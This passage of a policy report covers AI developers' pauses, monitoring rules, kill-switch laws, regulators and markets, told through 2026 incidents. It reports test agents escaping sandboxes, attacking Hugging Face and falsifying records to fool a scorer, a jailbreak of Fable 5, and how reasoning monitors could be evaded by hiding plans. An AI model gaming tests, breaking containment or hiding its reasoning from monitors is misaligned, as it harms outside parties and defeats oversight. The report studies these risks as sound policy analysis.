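METR's investigation is the best outside evidence about the agents' motives, but it had limits. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed seven questions with the company, none of them about whether the agents had tried to avoid being shut down. The period they studied ended on 13 July, before OpenAI began stopping anything. There was too much material for them to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

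### OpenAI's pause and its new rules

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold while it gathered more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

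On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it came from the same family as the second internal model, which attacked OpenAI's network on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI later gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

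The pause is good evidence for people who expect developers to hold back, because OpenAI slowed work inside the company and accepted the setback. But the pause was temporary, and a version of Astra is now on sale. Anthropic did not pause its own work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

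OpenAI also changed how it monitors its models. It already used AI to read models' written reasoning, but mainly for internal coding agents and its most important training runs, which it had considered the riskiest work. This monitoring did not cover the July tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The new rules include the following:

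- Monitors must cover all training by reinforcement learning, and all tests, in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra they must cover every use with tools.
- The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is severe, staff then have the 30 minutes that Scribner described to establish that it is false or pause the work.
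- OpenAI is building a way to stop every test of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.
- It is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

If everything works, people should pause a dangerous run within about an hour of the monitors detecting it. That is much less than the 13 hours in which the agents spread through Hugging Face's servers, though later models may move faster. But a monitor must first recognise the danger. In July this would have been fairly easy, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning. A model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

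Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored work uses. A company in a close race could save much of that by monitoring less, and outsiders would have difficulty telling.

### Similar breaches at Anthropic and Meta

Models from Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, broke into other people's systems during tests. After the OpenAI case, Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving Claude models. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. In August Meta disclosed that a model it was still developing had hacked an outside system. An independent testing company had set up the test wrongly and left the model with internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new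 model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The disclosures added to support in Congress for an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

Anthropic's finding is reassuring about its models' goals, but less so about containment. OpenAI's agents also had no goal beyond passing a test, yet they broke out of their sandboxes and attacked another company. A developer that prepares only for a model with secret goals may overlook the risk from one that is very persistent in completing its assigned task.

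### What the law requires

Most rules for AI take effect when a company offers a model to other people. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also covers internal use. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53 Artificial Intelligence Models*, large developers of frontier models must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Under the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, developers can submit them confidentially, so the public may never see them.

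Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" and state whether internal use was involved. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger. But the definition is narrow. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and that a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

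OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the July attack under SB 53. No injuries were reported, and lawyers could argue over whether falsifying records to fool a test scorer meets the condition about deception. OpenAI still told the public within a day of connecting its agents to the break-in, much sooner than the usual deadline. The quarterly summaries might not have helped either, because the whole episode could have fallen between two of them. Only 68 days passed between the first message on the agents' board and the alert of 19 July.

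The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further in some respects. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess and reduce the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the code requires a full report on a model's risks only when the company puts the model on the European market, so a model used only inside the company might never have one.

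Both sets of rules rely on the developer to notice what its models are doing. A five-day deadline that starts when a company learns of a breach does not cover the eight days before the company learns of it.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their strongest models, and were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. It also reported Anthropic's answer that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

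A company has good reasons to keep a dangerous model internal. Criminals cannot use it, rivals cannot train their own models on its answers, and the company can switch it off without interrupting service to paying customers. Keeping a model internal works best against misuse, as do Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview and its later pause on general releases.

Keeping a model internal does much less to prevent harm that the model causes on its own initiative. The main model in the July attack was already internal-only, and the company's own tests gave it the opportunity to attack. Keeping models internal also means that outside researchers find fewer of their faults, and it could widen the gap between what a company can do and what the public knows it can do, which is how Apollo's second route begins. A company could reduce both problems by letting outside evaluators examine its internal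 models, as METR did in its assessment of the four companies.

Amodei also announced in November that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The delay addresses Apollo's first route because it gives people time to look for problems before a new model starts helping to build its successors. If a model turned out to be untrustworthy, Anthropic would have less of the model's work to check or throw away.

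The rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened during testing, which is what the 14 days are for. The events at OpenAI also suggest that two weeks may be too short. About 14 days passed between the first message on the agents' board and the day an internal team saw an agent using it. OpenAI then took another eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

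## Whether regulators would act in time

A regulator may restrain companies that do not restrain themselves. Officials would need to receive a warning, have the power to order a halt, and use it, but they would not need to understand AI better than the people who build it. Governments have restrained the makers of other dangerous products, and their successes with medicines, aircraft and the ozone layer are the best evidence that they could do it again.

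In the autumn of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans because its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent. No law required the company to test it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the label called it an elixir, which should contain alcohol, and it had none. Inspectors recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons the company had made. The following June, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. That law helped the FDA act before the harm the next time. From 1960, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence. Her refusal kept the drug off the American market, while it injured more than 10,000 babies elsewhere.

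Even an experienced regulator with a clear warning, a known manufacturer and full legal power to ground an aircraft can wait too long. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing 189 people. In December, the American regulator estimated that the model might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people, and regulators grounded every 737 MAX within days.

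The protection of the ozone layer is the best precedent for regulators acting before the worst harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

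In all three cases, regulators could identify the companies responsible, and the harm was visible through its victims or through instruments. It also came slowly enough, or in small enough pieces, for people to learn from it. Regulators can identify the companies that build frontier AI, at least until somebody publishes a model's weights. The harm from AI accidents and crimes may also be visible, and slow or small enough to learn from. But if a system hid its intentions, there would be no visible harm to alert regulators, and a sudden loss of control would leave no time to learn.

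### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why regulators so often seem to be too early or too late. He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so much a part of life that changing it is slow and expensive.

One of his examples is the motor car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Tarring the roads solved that problem, but by the time people understood what cars did to cities and to the air, millions had arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

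Collingridge wanted decision-makers to assume they would be wrong and to choose options they could reverse, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. In his account, people can discover a good decision's mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. He called such decisions corrigible, a word AI researchers later borrowed.

By this standard, selling access to a model on the company's own servers is a fairly reversible decision, while publishing the weights is one of the least reversible a company can make. Collingridge's advice also favours keeping older models and trained staff in reserve.

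AI may make the dilemma worse because people may come to depend on it before its dangers are understood. More than a billion people already use it, and companies have built their work around it, while researchers still disagree about whether the most serious dangers exist. Regulators who wait until the dangers are clear may find that they can no longer halt AI without major disruption.

### The pacing problem

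Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if parliaments worked instantly, but they do not. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and colleagues called the widening gap between technology and law the pacing problem in a 2011 collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant described two causes. Lawmakers write rules for a technology as it stands and seldom plan for it to change. The institutions that could update those rules have meanwhile become slower:

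- Legislatures take up few subjects at a time, usually after a scandal or disaster, and partisan deadlock can stop them even then.
- Agencies have to gather evidence, publish a draft, answer comments and defend the result in court.
- Courts wait for somebody to sue, and then decide by looking back at earlier cases.

Critics, including Meg Leta Jones in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018), object that this account treats technology as though it developed by itself and the law only reacted to it. Laws on patents, liability and privacy affect what companies build. A company that expects to pay for the damage its agents do will design them differently from one that does not.

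Existing laws also apply to a new AI system from the day it is released. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release and ten days after a leak of users' data. It acted under a privacy law that the European Union had adopted in 2016, so it did not have to wait for a law about chatbots. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after making changes.

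Acting quickly can also go wrong, because rules written before anyone understands a technology can burden safe versions of it and miss dangerous ones. A British law of 1865 required somebody to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, at first carrying a red flag. It applied to early motor cars until 1896 and did nothing about the harms that cars later caused.

These objections weaken the claim that law must always lag. They support relying on regulators most strongly where regulators already have a power that fits the danger. A privacy authority can act on leaked data, but officials have no comparable body of law for judging when an AI system is about to escape human control.

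### Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

In June 2026 an order from the American government led Anthropic to switch off two of the most capable AI models in the world in a single evening. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and had given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for every customer. They were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic gives its own account of that day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

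The department acted quickly by using an old power. Export law lets it send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

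Anthropic says the letter did not specify the danger. It later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). The model had identified several software security flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

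Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the problem was. In the company's tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could have used another model.

Before the release, the government had also joined Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff in spending thousands of hours looking for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. The safeguard Pinker had in mind, testing before use, was therefore in place, but officials still changed their minds three days after the launch.

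### Whether the order was lawful

The legal basis looked weak once Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security.

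It is less clear whether using a model over the internet exports anything. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company releases the actual technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the weights. The department could reply that rivals can distil the model from its answers. But the rules do not treat ordinary finished software as released technology, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

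Rozenshtein also considers the argument that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That might justify blocking those answers. It would justify blocking every answer to every foreigner only if Anthropic's filters could not distinguish the controlled answers from the rest, and the two sides disputed whether they could.

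Other critics objected to the procedure. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented and warned that private, one-off directives leave the public guessing about the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. The Defence Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic, which added to suspicions of a vendetta.

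The department approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that the company had also agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

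### What the withdrawal says about an official off switch

Officials acted against one of the country's most valuable companies within three days of the release, and hundreds of millions of people lost access that night. This is strong evidence against the view that governments are too slow or too timid to stop a popular AI product.

The order is weaker evidence that regulators would stop a catastrophe. The warning came from another company, which was both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. The danger was misuse by outsiders, so cutting off customers was a sensible response. The order did not require Anthropic to stop running the models, and its American employees could lawfully keep using them. A similar order would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI a few weeks later.

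Anthropic also obeyed at once. If it had refused and gone to court, the doubts about the law would have mattered much more. A letter to Anthropic would not have stopped a system that had already copied itself to other computers.

An official who acts quickly on thin evidence will stop many safe models. Suppose one new model in 50 is dangerous, and a regulator halts 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. The share of halted models that are really dangerous is

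(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 14%

so six of every seven halts are false alarms. That could be a price worth paying, since an interruption of two or three weeks costs far less than a catastrophe. But the companies and their customers would see mostly false alarms, and would press the government to use the power less. Anthropic argued that the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied it to everyone.

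### Voluntary testing

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Donald Trump had signed an executive order directing federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release, and officials would help choose trusted partners who could use the model early.

Thirty days is enough to check for known dangers, such as skill at hacking, but probably too short to find a problem that appears only after months of use. Early access to a finished model also does not cover the time when a company is already using it internally.

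The framework does not penalize companies for staying out. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The threat of another letter may therefore make voluntary testing work better than the framework's terms suggest, but the threat depends on officials being willing to send one and on a legal theory that courts may reject. OpenAI seems to have responded to the threat. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

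Anthropic wants Congress to let the government block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein agrees that Congress should set the standards if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off.

### Laws that require an off switch

California came close to requiring an off switch in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to shut down the model and every copy under its control. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest models and did not take into account how people used them. LeCun, whose argument against worrying relies on off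 switches, also opposed the bill. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans but not to have an off switch.

Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, revived the idea on 23 July 2026. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that needed more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have to make such companies:

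- keep the ability to stop the system running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts;
- report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

Once the department decided that an incident had occurred, it could order a company to slow, restrict or shut down the system. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the weights and logs, and inspectors would check that the shutdown had worked. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. These powers would settle many of the questions about authority that slow a shutdown under present law.

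The department could act before anyone dies, because the incidents in the bill include interference with a shutdown instruction and an AI system hiding its abilities or actions from monitors. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Examples are changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights without permission.

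But none of this counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exception makes sense, because testers deliberately provoke such behaviour and should not have to report every success. It might also exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had never released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Lawyers could argue that the exception does not cover the attack, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached the internet.

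The draft of Lieu and Moran's bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the break-in. The bill looked like a response to the attack because they introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part, but its drafters were already preparing for a danger they had foreseen in general terms. Even so, their definitions may not cover one of the first serious cases.

The department can give orders only to the companies the bill covers, so it could not recall weights that somebody had already downloaded or stolen. Also, a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of finding it, even if the defect is an off switch that fails when the government tries to use it.

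Safety groups welcomed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth most senior post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If the bill passed, the department would have 90 days to write the rules. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, and as introduced would stop states from adding their own. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect the public better than the federal rules would.

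### Britain's refusal

British politicians proposed a broader power, but the government rejected it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The text, given in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, calls these "last-resort powers". In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones made a similar proposal and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

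On 11 September 2026 the Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available abroad or somebody there developed another.

A national switch could protect British hospitals and power stations from a system running in a British data centre. The government was right that it could not stop a worldwide system, but that is a poor reason to do without one. The Fable 5 order shows that one country can sometimes turn a model off for everybody, if the developer is within its reach. Britain has no frontier developer, so its orders would have less effect than Washington's.

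Despite this refusal, the government moved to regulate AI companies in October, when it proposed its own clause for the same bill. The clause would let it inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause, and that friction with regulators already limits Britain's access to models. She cites research which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Those delays do harm, particularly when defenders need the newest models to find security flaws.

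### The European timetable

The European Union started earlier than anyone else and shows how long a comprehensive law takes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties arrive in stages:

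| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| August 2026, with a proposed delay to December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| August 2027, with a proposed delay to August 2028 | Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

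The Commission proposed the two delays in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. This is the kind of problem Marchant described. The delays have little effect on the risk of catastrophe because the proposal did not change the timetable for the most capable general-purpose models. Since August, the Commission has been able to tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model in the European market, and to fine it for refusing. This power is closer to an official off switch than anything Congress has passed, but it does not cover the model's use elsewhere.

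### From warning to binding rule

How quickly governments act seems to depend mostly on whether they already have the power they need.

| Warning | Response | Power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5, June 2026 | Export order | Existing | 3 days |
| Leak of ChatGPT users' data, March 2023 | Italy's block | Existing | 10 days |
| First 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | American grounding | Existing | 4½ months |
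| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, autumn 1937 | Drug safety law | New | About 8 months |
| SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | SB 53 in force, without an off switch | New | 23 months |
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU duties for general-purpose models | New | 32 months |
| Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol signed | New | 13 years |
| OpenAI's disclosure, July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | New | Not passed after 4 months |

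The starting dates are a matter of judgement and the cases are not a random sample, but the gap between the two kinds of response is large. Open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones at hacking within about four to seven months. Even a legislature that moved as fast as Congress did in 1938 could therefore pass a law about a dangerous ability after anyone could download a model that had it.

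A power that exists in advance helps only if somebody sees the danger and the order can reach the system. Suppose that half of all potential catastrophes begin with a clear warning about a model on a known company's servers, and that regulators would stop 90% of those. In the other half, nobody notices in time or the model is already out of reach, and regulators would stop only 10%. Overall they would prevent

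0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

Halving the risk would be a great achievement for any regulator, and it would reduce a 1% chance of catastrophe to 0.5%. Assuming that regulators fail 5% of the time reduces it to 0.05%. To justify the lower figure, regulators would have to be almost as good at stopping dangers that nobody reports to them as they are at stopping reported ones.

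## Whether markets, insurers and courts would act in time

Even without a new law, a company that sells a dangerous product can lose customers, insurance cover and lawsuits. LeCun was relying on customers when he told The Hub that people would not want dangerous AI systems. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a much fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

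### The case for trusting the market

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effect on productivity to take decades too, however fast the models improve.

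Slow adoption gives companies time to find faults. They try a new system on minor jobs first and trust it with more only if it does well. In the essay's example, someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, people shut it down and redesign it, so a system that takes orders too literally never gets control of anything important. The essay concludes that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

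Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to fill the gaps that markets leave, and they exclude military AI from their argument. They call catastrophic misalignment (an advanced system acting against its developer's or user's intent) a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. Their argument can support a near-zero estimate, but they give no probability of catastrophe themselves.

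They keep their main claim in later writing. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, says that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when developers create it. In a footnote, they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change, and they have founded a research group to measure it.

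Three steps in the argument are empirical:

1. Organisations are slow to adopt AI for work in which mistakes are costly.
2. A system that is hard to control reveals this in minor work, before anyone trusts it with more.
3. A company that loses control of its product pays for it.

### How fast companies have adopted agents

Most companies still do not rely on AI agents. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* finds that only a small minority have them in meaningful production, beyond chatbots with a few extra abilities. Estimates vary widely, probably because people define "agent" and "in production" differently. Ellison (2026), citing the technology company Cisco, reports that 85% of enterprises are testing agents but only 5% are running them. Basu (2026) puts the share running agents at 11%, and Forkast (2026) puts it at 31%, up from 9% in 2024. If Forkast's figures are right, the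 share more than tripled in two years, much faster than factories adopted electric motors.

The reasons for the delay matter as much as its length. Forkast lists the main obstacles as checking what agents do (64%), governance and compliance (57%) and unreliable models (51%). These obstacles fit the claim that companies refuse systems they can't control. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind. But Wharton Human-AI Research's *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn’t Technology* attributes the delay to people's reluctance to rely on agents. That reluctance may fade as agents become familiar, whether or not they have become safe.

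A developer can sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption very quickly. According to the 2025 guide, almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day, which is good evidence that people can have access to a model without using it. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically.

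Average adoption rates also hide the fastest adopters. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a June 2026 essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, calls adoption in software engineering "exceptionally rapid" and notes that the profession has few regulatory barriers. AI developers use their own models before anyone else can. The main model in the July attack on Hugging Face had no customers, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy gave no protection against the attack. The attack is the clearest evidence against the view that AI's risks arise mainly at deployment.

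*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Slow adoption in 2026 is evidence that the effects are gradual now, but weaker evidence that adoption would stay slow if agents were reliable enough for everyone to want them.

### What a trial can find

Trials are good at finding frequent failures. If an agent ruins one task in 20, a company will notice within days and reject it. But an agent that does something disastrous once in 10 million tasks has a 99.9% chance of getting through a 10,000-task trial without a disaster. If its customers then give it a million tasks a day, they can expect a disaster about every ten days. Companies that choose agents for their reliability therefore screen out those that fail often, but not those that fail rarely and disastrously.

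Companies also buy products that don't work. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the signs it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but it also shows that selling an error-prone system can make business sense until someone outside the company checks it.

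### Customers

The quickest corrections happen when users can see the fault. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. But users had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had trained the model partly on their ratings of its answers, and it launched the update because people in a small trial seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

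Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of safety being good for business. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the market. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was more aggressive. On 2 October 2023 one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024, 14 months after the crash. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) adds that Cruise paid the victim roughly $10 million and that regulators fined it for being less than truthful. Uber sold its self-driving unit 33 months after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018.

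Waymo's faults show that a correction may need several attempts. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that Waymo issued a recall after its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, and that Austin officials reported more incidents after an earlier software update. On 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. Within a week Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one of them still had no fix.

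In the Cruise case and in Waymo's November freeway pause, a regulator acted before customers did. Regulators could act because it was clear which company's car was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still disagree about what harm the feeds cause and market forces arguably fell short. They also accept that markets often fail to provide safety without regulation, because buyers find it hard to judge.

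Customers may stay even after an obvious failure. Parametrix, which insures companies against computer outages, estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, more than CrowdStrike's sales for the year. CrowdStrike still kept about 97% of its subscription revenue, partly because changing security software is slow and expensive. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users ten weeks after it disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It might have had more users without the attack, but customers did not leave en masse.

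### Insurers

An insurer can make a company pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. If one policyholder in 100 makes a $2 million claim each year, the insurer must charge every policyholder at least $20,000 a year. If using an unsupervised agent doubles the chance of a claim, the insurer should charge a company that uses one another $20,000, which gives the company a reason to supervise the agent. The insurer can also require safeguards, or exclude losses caused by the agent from the policy, which leaves the company to bear them itself.

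Insurance News' *Silent alarm* (2026) reported in April that insurers were moving to shut down their exposure to AI, and Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described the same trend in July. By November, AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury to other people and damage to their property, and through policies that cover professional mistakes. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warned insurance brokers that most of their clients had not checked whether they were covered.

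Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI, so she has a commercial interest in the problem, but other reports also describe cover as uncertain. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found that most insurers' policies did not mention AI. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

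An exclusion makes a company more careful only if the company knows about it. It also gives the insurer little reason to study the risk or inspect anyone's safeguards. Exclusions are therefore a much weaker safeguard than premiums. They also do not show that insurers expect a catastrophe.

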